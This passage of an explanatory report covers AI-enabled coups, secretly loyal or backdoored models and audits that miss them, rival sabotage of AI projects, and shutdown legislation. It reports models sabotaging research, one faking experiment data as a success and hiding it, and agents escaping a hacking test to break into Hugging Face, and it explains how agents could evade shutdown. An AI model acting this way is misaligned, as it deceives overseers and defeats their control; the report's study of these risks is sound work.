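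These are sensible questions, but the NSA runs the board's secretariat and is also one of the main users of the flaws. The rules exempt some flaws that the government has promised a supplier or foreign partner not to reveal. It is not publicly known whether EternalBlue ever went through the process. In May 2017 senators from both parties introduced a bill to write the process into law, which would have made it harder for a later administration to change, but Congress did not pass it.

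#### What this means for a secret AI system

EternalBlue was a small program that one person could carry out of a building. The weights of a large model are much bigger and harder to use, so in those respects an AI system is easier to protect.

Recovering from the theft of a model would be harder than recovering from the NSA's loss of EternalBlue. The NSA could warn one company, which wrote a fix within weeks, but the worst damage came two to three months after the fix was available because many organisations had not installed it. Nobody could issue a fix for a stolen model. Defenders would have to prepare for everything the model could do, and if the project had been secret, they might not know what that was.

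The NSA also benefited from keeping EternalBlue secret, but others were harmed when the exploit leaked, including English hospitals and a Danish shipping company. They had no part in the decision to keep it, and the agency did not have to compensate them. A government that kept a powerful AI system to itself would face the same temptation to give more weight to the intelligence it gained than to the risk for everyone else. The NSA's new role in classifying AI models already gives it a similar conflict of interest.

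EternalBlue shows that state custody can fail for years without the public knowing, and that any plan for a central project should include what to do after a theft. It is not evidence that a private company would be a safer holder than the state, and the lapses at Anthropic and OpenAI showed that the companies have not done better.

### How rivals might respond

A central project could also provoke the countries it was meant to outpace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI, argues that other states would have a strong reason to stop one country from building a superintelligence. That country could dominate them if the project succeeded, and the system might threaten everyone if the country lost control of it.

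Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run or disable its computers, and finally bomb the data centre or its power supply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes relations between the great powers, and that governments should make it more stable. They suggest stating clearly which projects would provoke sabotage, building large data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect one another. They criticise the idea of an AI Manhattan Project because satellites would spot a huge compound in the desert and China would be unlikely to accept the project.

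Critics doubt that states could see enough for this to work. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called it an "observability problem" in 2025. States can count data centres by satellite, but they cannot see from orbit that researchers have found a much more efficient way to train a model. A state might miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a harmless project by misreading the signs. Spies could provide some of the missing information, since AI companies leak a good deal, as the break-in to Anthropic's Slack showed. But the tighter security that supporters want for a central project would make it harder for rivals to reassure themselves.

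The threat may also be hard to believe. Under the Cold War doctrine, each side promised to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which everyone would notice. Here a state would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, against a country with nuclear weapons. Leaders unwilling to risk nuclear war over a training run could still use cyberattacks, but those might only delay the project. Engineers can repair a data centre or move the work to another one, and sabotage does not erase copies of the weights or what the researchers know.

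There is also no obvious point at which a rival should act. Companies improve their models every few months, and AI already speeds up their research, so a bid for monopoly could look like ordinary business until it was nearly complete. A rival that set its limit too early would have to attack commercial companies, but if it waited too long, the leading state might already have systems good enough to defend the project.

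Even if these objections are right and sabotage would not reliably deter anyone, a government could still try it. That possibility weakens the security argument for a single site, because keeping the weights in one place makes them easier to guard against thieves but also gives an attacker a single target. Several sites would survive an attack better, but each would need its own copy of the weights and its own trusted staff. Hastings-Woodhouse's verification project is one attempt to reduce the motive for sabotage. She would keep it outside the secret core, with looser security rules, so that its researchers could work with foreign scientists on ways for each country to check what the other was training.

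## Misuse by whoever holds it: the study of AI-enabled coups

Guards, vetting and inspections can protect a dangerous AI system from thieves and saboteurs, but they do little to restrain the person in charge of it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) conclude that a small group, or even one person, could take over a country, including an established democracy, using AI systems that are better than the best human experts at hacking, persuasion, political strategy and weapons design.

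The research organisation Forethought published the study in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible culprit in an AI-enabled coup starts out wanting a modest amount of extra power and only later sees a chance to take much more. They make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, resign or go to the press. One of Davidson and colleagues' examples comes from October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The prosecutor still lost his job, but the refusals alerted the country, and Nixon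 resigned within ten months. An AI system doing those officials' work might have carried out the order without objecting.

The study estimates the size of an AI workforce from computing power. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If an AI system needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American worker. The range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but even the lowest figure is about twice the number of active-duty soldiers in the US Army.

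The same AI workforce would help a new ruler stay in power. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a government can't function without the people who take part. A ruler with enough AI workers could ignore a strike and later discard the allies who helped with the coup.

### AI workers loyal to a leader

Leaders could openly demand AI systems that obey them personally, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. The researchers do not expect this to happen by default, because lawmakers and the public would want the systems to follow the law. But leaders have legitimate authority, and it is hard to write rules for cases where that authority conflicts with the law. If an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, the robots will follow an illegal order in some situations. A soldier may recognise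 a coup and refuse to take part, but a robot may have too little information about recent events to recognise one, or may accept a carefully prepared legal argument.

A head of state would need few steps to turn this kind of loyalty into power. Presidents often command the armed forces already, so it sounds reasonable for them to demand that military systems obey them. Even without robots, a president could replace civil servants with loyal AI systems, including the staff of election commissions and other bodies that exist to check the executive. Governments also have many legal powers that they use sparingly because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could pursue every opponent for minor offences and overlook the same offences by friends.

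An agency chief, such as a general or the director of an intelligence service, commands fewer systems and has a superior who can dismiss the chief. A coup would then work only if the systems kept obeying the chief after the dismissal. The head of a company can replace staff with obedient AI systems more easily than government officials can, since no legislature has to agree, but those systems mostly do research and write software. In one of the study's scenarios, a company uses its lead in AI to earn trillions of dollars and build factories full of robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small armed drones. This would take a long time, and regulators would have many chances to notice it.

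### Loyalties hidden during training

A leader who could not openly demand obedience from an AI system might get it secretly. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing.

A chief executive could seek power by telling the company's AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would build it into its successor, until the army eventually bought a descendant. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says the danger begins when AI systems match human experts in AI research. The loyalty must also survive later training. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, the attacker must either teach the model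 to resist correction or plant the loyalty at the very end of training. Even a loyalty planted that late could be removed, because developers keep training their models after release.

Company heads are in the best position to do this, since they control the training and can overrule the people who guard it. A president would need engineers to do the work and keep quiet about it. Foreign intelligence services could also try. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes them as having almost unlimited budgets and lists hacking and recruiting insiders among the ways they could gain access.

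An agency chief who ran a central AI project would have the same access as the head of an AI company, plus a guaranteed military customer. In the study's hypothetical scenario, the government appoints such a chief, Nathan Reeves, to build superintelligence. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has those systems build the same hidden loyalty into everything they design. When the president moves towards a war, Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

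The closest real case is much milder. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and said it arose from the model's information about its origins. If that is right, nobody planted a loyalty, but xAI still released a model that deferred to the company's owner and did not tell users.

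### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A leader could also use AI systems that nobody else has, even if the army and civil service use none. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to train the best models, and a government might merge those companies' work into one project. A company that automates its research could also pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. If that happened, a company that kept its newest model private for those four months would have a model about three years ahead of the ones its customers use. This is one researcher's forecast, but the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic makes it more plausible.

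Access could also narrow inside the company. Employees might lose access to dangerous abilities for good safety reasons, while the chief executive insists on unrestricted and unmonitored use. Once AI systems do the research, few employees need the strongest models for their jobs, so fewer people would witness any misuse.

Someone with this advantage could find flaws in many military systems at once, disable some and take over the rest. The head of an AI company would have these abilities first but could hardly use them against the state without committing an obvious crime. A president would probably get them later but would have lawful reasons to use them for surveillance, prosecutions and emergency measures. Agency chiefs may be the only people cleared to use the best hacking tools. In another of the study's scenarios, a few officers hack an AI adviser that most of the army relies on. The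 adviser tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded, and nobody resists.

Internal-only use and secret state projects create this kind of exclusive access by design, even when the holder's only aim is safety.

### Protections, and what weakens them

Davidson and colleagues would start with the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. These should require the model to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone, including the company's own executives, get around security or build a hidden loyalty into another model. Contracts with governments should contain similar rules, so that neither side can drop them alone. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic shows how a government may react when a supplier insists on limits.

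An owner can remove such rules by retraining the model, and companies already keep versions with few safeguards for research. The rules therefore depend on security that restrains even the most senior people. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people to approve any use of an unrestricted model and having different teams control different stages of training. The company would also record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and check regularly that the weights still match it.

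Independent auditors would check for hidden loyalties by examining the weights, the training data, and the code and its full edit history. The company would log who uses its strongest systems and for what, and let trusted outsiders read the logs. Several parties would have access to those systems. The army would buy from more than one supplier and divide command so that no single person could direct enough machines for a coup.

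| Protection | Effect of secrecy | Effect of a single project |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that apply even to the owner | Outsiders cannot read the rules or learn whether an unrestricted version exists | Buyers cannot turn to a supplier with stricter rules |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Auditors may not get the training data and code | No outsider has equally good tools, and the AI systems that help with the audit may share the loyalty |
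| Access for several parties | People cannot ask to use a system they have never heard of | No rival system is good enough to check this one |
| Logs open to outsiders | Only insiders can spot a suspicious request | Outside checks still work if courts and legislators can read the logs |
| Several military suppliers | Little effect | All military systems depend on one source |

A single project does the most damage to audits and to the choice of suppliers. It might still reduce theft and slow a race between companies, so Davidson and colleagues accept it where other risks make it necessary. Even then, they would leave as much as possible in private hands, license several companies to sell access to the project's models, and have legislators, courts and ideally allied governments help oversee it.

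### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Researchers have started to test audits by planting secret loyalties in models. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. In all other conversations it was supposed to behave normally. The training data were about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, the user had no such views or the politician was somebody else, and the model refused to help.

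The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that should have triggered it, at most 2.5% of conversations without the trigger, and at most 1% of those about a different politician. The smallest model learned the loyalty as well as one about twenty times larger.

Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits, which try to detect the loyalty through conversation alone. They used five techniques, such as asking the model about the loyalty directly or writing the beginning of its answer and letting it continue, and tried each technique 30 times on each model. Auditors who knew only that a secret loyalty might exist never found it, and neither did those who also knew the trigger. When auditors knew the politician's name, the most successful combination of technique and model worked in 17% of attempts.

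Petri, an automated auditing program, could not reliably tell the trained models from untrained ones unless it had both the name and the trigger. Even then there were false alarms. The smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of these conversations before it had any loyalty training.

Checking the training data worked better. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the worst rating were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was. These samples are tiny, though a single discovery would be enough to start an investigation. A careful attacker might leave nothing to discover, since other researchers have passed traits to models through data that looks harmless. The monitor may also be vulnerable. *A research agenda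 for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger, in a safety classifier.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of hidden behaviour. It uses 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

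The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second model write many different openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that analyse the model's internals helped in some cases but never did as well. Results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Average success across the tools was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. An attacker would presumably choose the methods that produced the hardest group.

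Two other exercises had better results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor and an AI assistant five models to examine. The pair identified all three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. In a 2025 contest that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. According to Davidson and colleagues, the team that failed could only talk to the model, while teams with its training data succeeded. This supports Davidson and colleagues' demand that auditors get the training data as well as the chance to question the model.

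A hidden loyalty must benefit somebody, which helps auditors narrow their search. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 priority suspects, and between 500 and 2,000 more if auditors include every insider with access to training. Testing 25 suspects with 100 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 50,000 conversations, which a large developer could run. But the list of possible triggers is open-ended, and Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical.

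It may be easier to watch the attacker. Someone who uses AI systems as researchers to plant a loyalty in a model has to tell them what to do, probably in ordinary language, and the company's logs will record the request unless its senior executives are exempt from logging. Models from different companies can also check one another, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted all of them, but this check fails if one company gets far ahead of the rest.

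Nobody has yet shown a model that flexibly pursues its principal's interests over months while waiting for the right moment to act. The experiments therefore tested crude loyalties in fairly small models, and the auditors missed many of those loyalties.

### Would AI replace enough people?

A coup does not require a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But such small groups can win only if the rest of the army stands aside, and it might not do so in a stable democracy, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. A partly automated army would still contain many people who could resist, unless somebody had convinced them that it was hopeless.

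Robots are also harder to produce than software. The study cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1, but acknowledges that robots need major technical progress before they can match people. Amodei said in 2026 that AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. A coup by robot soldiers therefore looks like the most distant of the study's scenarios. Officials are easier to replace than soldiers because much of their work is reading, writing and deciding cases, which does not require robots. A president who replaces them gradually can describe each step as a way to save money.

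The argument also assumes that AI workers obey. In 2026 Anthropic described models that secretly sabotaged AI research they objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced some of the data in an experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted this only when asked directly. Neither a would-be dictator nor an honest developer could rely on such workers, so honest developers have strong reason to train this behaviour out. If they succeed, AI systems will refuse to help with a coup only when someone has deliberately trained them to refuse.

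If the AI systems used in a coup disobeyed its leaders, the outcome could be even worse than a successful coup. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI systems with power and cannot easily use people to control them at the same time. If the systems have aims of their own, they could keep that power.

### Are courts and elections enough?

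Existing institutions work reasonably well against slow and open attempts to seize power. Polish voters removed a governing party in 2023 after it had spent years weakening the courts. Judge Lin ruled against the Trump administration in its dispute with Anthropic. A company that openly built an army would lose its contracts and electricity, and its chief executive would probably be jailed.

Courts and elections depend on people to carry out their decisions. A court has no police force, and an election needs officials to count the votes and a defeated president's staff to leave. If the president has replaced those people with loyal AI systems, a court's judgment or an election result may have no effect. Davidson and colleagues also expect a leader with far better AI than the opposition to win elections through superior strategy and targeted persuasion, and then to use legal loopholes to remove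 checks one at a time. Voters might not realize anything was wrong until they could no longer stop it by voting.

A company head does not face voters. Competition law is the obvious tool against one who becomes too powerful, but lawsuits take years, and in the United States a monopoly is legal if the company gained it without anti-competitive conduct. The company head can also hide the size of the business by spreading it across subsidiaries and allies. An agency chief can lose the job in a day if the president and legislators know what the agency is doing, but in a secret project they might learn this mainly from the agency chief.

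A company head has the best technical means of staging a coup but commands no lawful force. A head of state commands lawful force but, for now, depends on companies for the technology, so each can restrain the other. State ownership would end that separation, as would one company becoming the army's only supplier of AI. Courts and elections are probably enough to deal with a company head who acts openly. They are weaker against a president who controls both the AI systems and the officials, and nearly useless against an AI system's secret loyalty that nobody has discovered.

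### Spreading the power

Some people would deal with concentrated power by giving everyone access to the same AI. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that limiting the strongest models to a few companies is itself dangerous. If everyone got their information through a secret model, whoever controlled it could shape what people believe and censor whatever they liked. If the weights were published, an opposition party could get the same legal and strategic advice as the president, and researchers anywhere could inspect the model for a hidden loyalty.

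But giving everyone the same model does not give them equal power, because a company with 100,000 times as many chips as a newspaper can run 100,000 times as many copies. The company can also publish one model while keeping a better one for itself. Wide release gives the means of mass harm to people who want to use them, and if a model can design a pathogen, giving it to more people makes nobody safer. Publishing weights creates another way to introduce hidden loyalties, because anyone can retrain a public model, as Lamerton and Roger did, and pass the altered version on.

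Davidson and colleagues would decide separately who gets access to each ability. They think nearly everyone should have access to strategic advice, because it does serious harm mainly when only one person has it. Hacking abilities should go first to the people who protect important systems, with others monitoring their use. Employees and auditors should share the AI research abilities, so that nobody can build loyalties that others lack the skill to detect. Military abilities should stay secret from the public, but several parts of the government should oversee them. This is more complicated than publishing everything. If a single model has all four abilities, its developer would have to rely on safeguards to separate them, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos.

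Leicht's *Locked Down* (2026) predicted that governments would not tolerate wide release. American officials accepted Fable 5 only because of its classifiers, and anyone can strip such safeguards from an open-weight model. He expects officials to raise similar objections to paid access, since customers may find jailbreaks, and to the companies' data centres, since spies may steal the weights. States have usually managed to restrict access to powerful technologies, such as missiles and supercomputers, and he thinks they could keep AI restricted too. A government that controls the chips and the best models can use them to monitor everyone else's AI development.

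Leicht calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He thinks strict security control is coming and that the risks behind it are real, so he would rather shape it than fight it. He would divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside organisations. The June order against Anthropic shows the need for this, because one department imposed it without needing another's agreement.

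Leicht's approach is safer than wide release for the most dangerous abilities, and it does not require trusting a single holder. But a legislative committee that knows only what an intelligence agency chooses to tell it has no real share of control. It needs its own experts and its own access to the models. Dividing control among government offices also protects little against a hidden loyalty if they all use AI from the same company. They would need models from different developers, and people able to notice when the answers differ.

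## Public oversight by law: shutdown orders and resident examiners

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control letter to stop two AI models, partly because Congress had never passed a law for shutting down a dangerous model. On July 23, House members introduced two bills that would create that power. A law can settle in advance who may order a shutdown, what evidence they need and how the order can be appealed. But it is of little use unless someone outside the company knows what the models are doing. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside examiners work inside their companies.

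### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the first bill, H.R. 9917, with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) links the bill to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The break-in had become public a week earlier.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. A company has to comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Until it did, the Act would exempt a start-up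 with a very dangerous model and few customers, and probably also a company that only published its model's weights for download.

Covered companies would need the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off one user or all of them, and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to tell Homeland Security about any "covered incident" they became aware of. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
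- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to slow, restrict or shut down the model. The secretary would act through CISA's director and would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate. The bill does not provide for deletion, since the company would have to preserve the weights. The company would also have to warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed the order, and officials would then check that it had.

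The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred". The secretary could not issue an order if a test showed that a model could design a pathogen but nobody had yet used it to do so.

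### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The bill would probably not have applied to the event that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", so government lawyers could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that a set of 898 prepared tasks qualifies.

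The bill also may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage. It applies to a company because of a system that the company offers to others and earns money from, and OpenAI did neither with this model. A court might decide that a company covered for one product must answer for all its large systems, but the text does not make this clear. Read literally, the bill might not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI began selling it on July 9 and so had earned nothing from it in the previous calendar year. CISA could correct that by changing the definition.

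The reporting deadline would not have helped Hugging Face either. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that the intruders were its own agents and said so publicly the next day, two weeks before a report would have been due. A report on an earlier problem might have mattered much more. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed that models in training had found ways onto the internet. If the bill had covered those models and the team's knowledge had counted as the company's, Homeland Security would have heard about the problem by mid-June, a month before the break-in.

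Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues against the whole approach in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He says the system behind the breach "was directed to do something, and then did it", and doubts that the government could use a switch quickly enough to stop an intrusion. His description is only half right, because OpenAI told the agents to solve hacking tasks but not to attack another company. His doubt about speed is better founded, since OpenAI itself did not know the agents were responsible until July 19 or 20, and nobody could have ordered it to stop them before then.

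A duty to keep a working shutdown switch could still be valuable. Regular tests might have exposed the fault in the automatic stop that failed at OpenAI in September. But that model was also in training, the stage where the bill is weakest.

### Who holds the switch

#### The company

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would let the developer decide when to shut a model down. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a way to shut it off. On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. According to the Turkish news site Anews, Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.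 The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* reports that Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary.

His approach gives officials no new power to use against companies they dislike, but it leaves the decision to the people who would lose money by shutting the model down. Most developers would presumably stop a model that was attacking hospitals. If a profitable model had a fault that might be serious, however, the company's managers would have a strong incentive to wait for more evidence.

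#### The commerce secretary

The other House bill, Republican Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), deals with most of the gaps that the Hugging Face breach exposes. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The secretary could act before any harm occurred, but only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

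Developers would also have to report any loss of control, even if it harmed nobody. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentator who is not a lawyer interprets this requirement as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The provision's wording supports that reading, since it exempts tests only when they are designed to provoke deception. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the July breach. It is less certain that the secretary could also have suspended OpenAI's research, because officials would have needed evidence that much worse damage was likely.

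The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement and expires after 45 days. The developer must first get a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order needs written findings and expires after 90 days, though the secretary can renew it on fresh evidence. Every order must state its basis and what would end it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

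These rules would have improved on the June letter to Anthropic, which gave no reasons and set no standard for lifting the restrictions. They would not necessarily have ended the shutdown sooner, because a developer has ten days to ask for a hearing and the secretary has another 30 to decide, while the June order lasted only 18 days. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it, so an administration could stop a company's main product for about six weeks without having to persuade a judge.

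The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, or no reason, might still try to use export controls. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so it offers little protection against a dangerous project that the government itself runs.

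*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties of the new under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules, license outside inspectors, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. Without experienced technical staff, the under secretary's office would depend on the companies to explain their own models.

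#### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already allows the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers apply from August 2, 2026. It can examine a model first, with access to the source code if necessary, and can make a developer's promises to reduce a serious risk binding. A developer that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

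The Commission has authority only over the European market, so a model it withdrew there could remain on sale in the United States. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as systems used only for military or national security purposes. The act would therefore have given the Commission little control over the models OpenAI was testing in July.

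| Law | Who decides | When | Unreleased models | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | After a listed incident | Probably exempt | Introduced in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When the developer chooses | Aimed at models on sale | Blocked in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | Covered | Referred to House committees |
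| EU AI Act | European Commission | When needed to enforce the act | Mostly exempt | In force |

None of the American bills has come close to passing. The AI Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties, and eight more Democrats signed on in early October, but the bill tracker PolicyRisk (2026) shows no recorded vote on it. The FRONTIER Act was referred to committee on the day Obernolte introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. The Senate had no timetable for voting on Kennedy's bill or two others on AI safety, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). All these bills expire when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

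### What exactly is switched off

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who uses the switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The bills differ on who may use it and when. They include less about what it should shut off, which is partly an engineering problem.

The smallest switches work on individual agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can stop one request, one session, one agent or a customer's whole account. It also blocks the passwords and other credentials that an agent needs to continue. Stopping a single misbehaving agent this way would be a proportionate response, and everyone else could go on working.

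Stopping the model itself affects far more people and may still not stop the agent. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. A harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can run on several computers at once. If OpenAI cut off a harness, the harness could send its requests to Anthropic instead, then to Google, then to a Chinese model. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop an agent.

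That conclusion is too strong for the most dangerous systems. If an agent is dangerous because its model is much better at hacking than any other, running it on a weaker model makes it much less dangerous. A shutdown is therefore most useful while the replication lag is long, and becomes less useful as other developers catch up.

The off switch with the widest reach would be built into the chips. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Such a switch could stop even a stolen model, if the thief ran it on those chips. Replacing the chips already in use would take years, and whoever issued the licences would gain power over every company and government that needed one.

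### Hospitals, politics and lost copies

Shutting down a model would hurt the businesses that rely on it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. Most doctors would not, but the AI Kill Switch Act does apply to large companies that build someone else's model into their own systems. A hospital would also lose any tool that depended on a model that was shut down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that the June order had already cut off British users without warning.

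The bill would address some of this by requiring CISA to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether to make companies move essential work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. In June, Anthropic's older models kept running, so customers who had prepared for an interruption could switch to them. An earlier version is less useful if it has the same fault. Hospitals would be safer with a tested substitute from another developer, or a way of working without AI for a few days. Hospitals also could not take part in the quick appeals under either House bill, which are open only to the developer.

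Thierer thinks a shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. The wording of the AI Kill Switch Act gives him some support, because its definition of loss of control includes any model that pursues an unintended goal outside testing, with no minimum level of harm. Models already do this fairly often in small ways, for instance by faking part of an experiment and presenting it as a success. If a model did that to a paying customer, the secretary could declare an incident, so an administration that wanted to punish a developer would probably find a reason. The main protection against abuse would be the requirement that any order be proportionate.

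The FRONTIER Act has a much higher threshold and puts the burden of justifying an order on the commerce secretary. That is closer to the kind of law Anthropic had asked for. Rozenshtein quotes Amodei as wanting safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei also wanted the decision to rest on a third-party assessment. The Act provides for such assessments but allows the secretary to act without one.

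A shutdown order cannot recall copies that the developer does not control. To limit this problem, the FRONTIER Act would extend an order to altered versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its answers. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, not a stranger who had downloaded the weights or a foreign company that had copied the model by distillation. Officials can intervene effectively against an open-weight model only before it is published, and the bill would let them do so if they recognised the danger early enough.

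### Examiners inside the companies

Officials can recognise a danger early only if someone tells them about it. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

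OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

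| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
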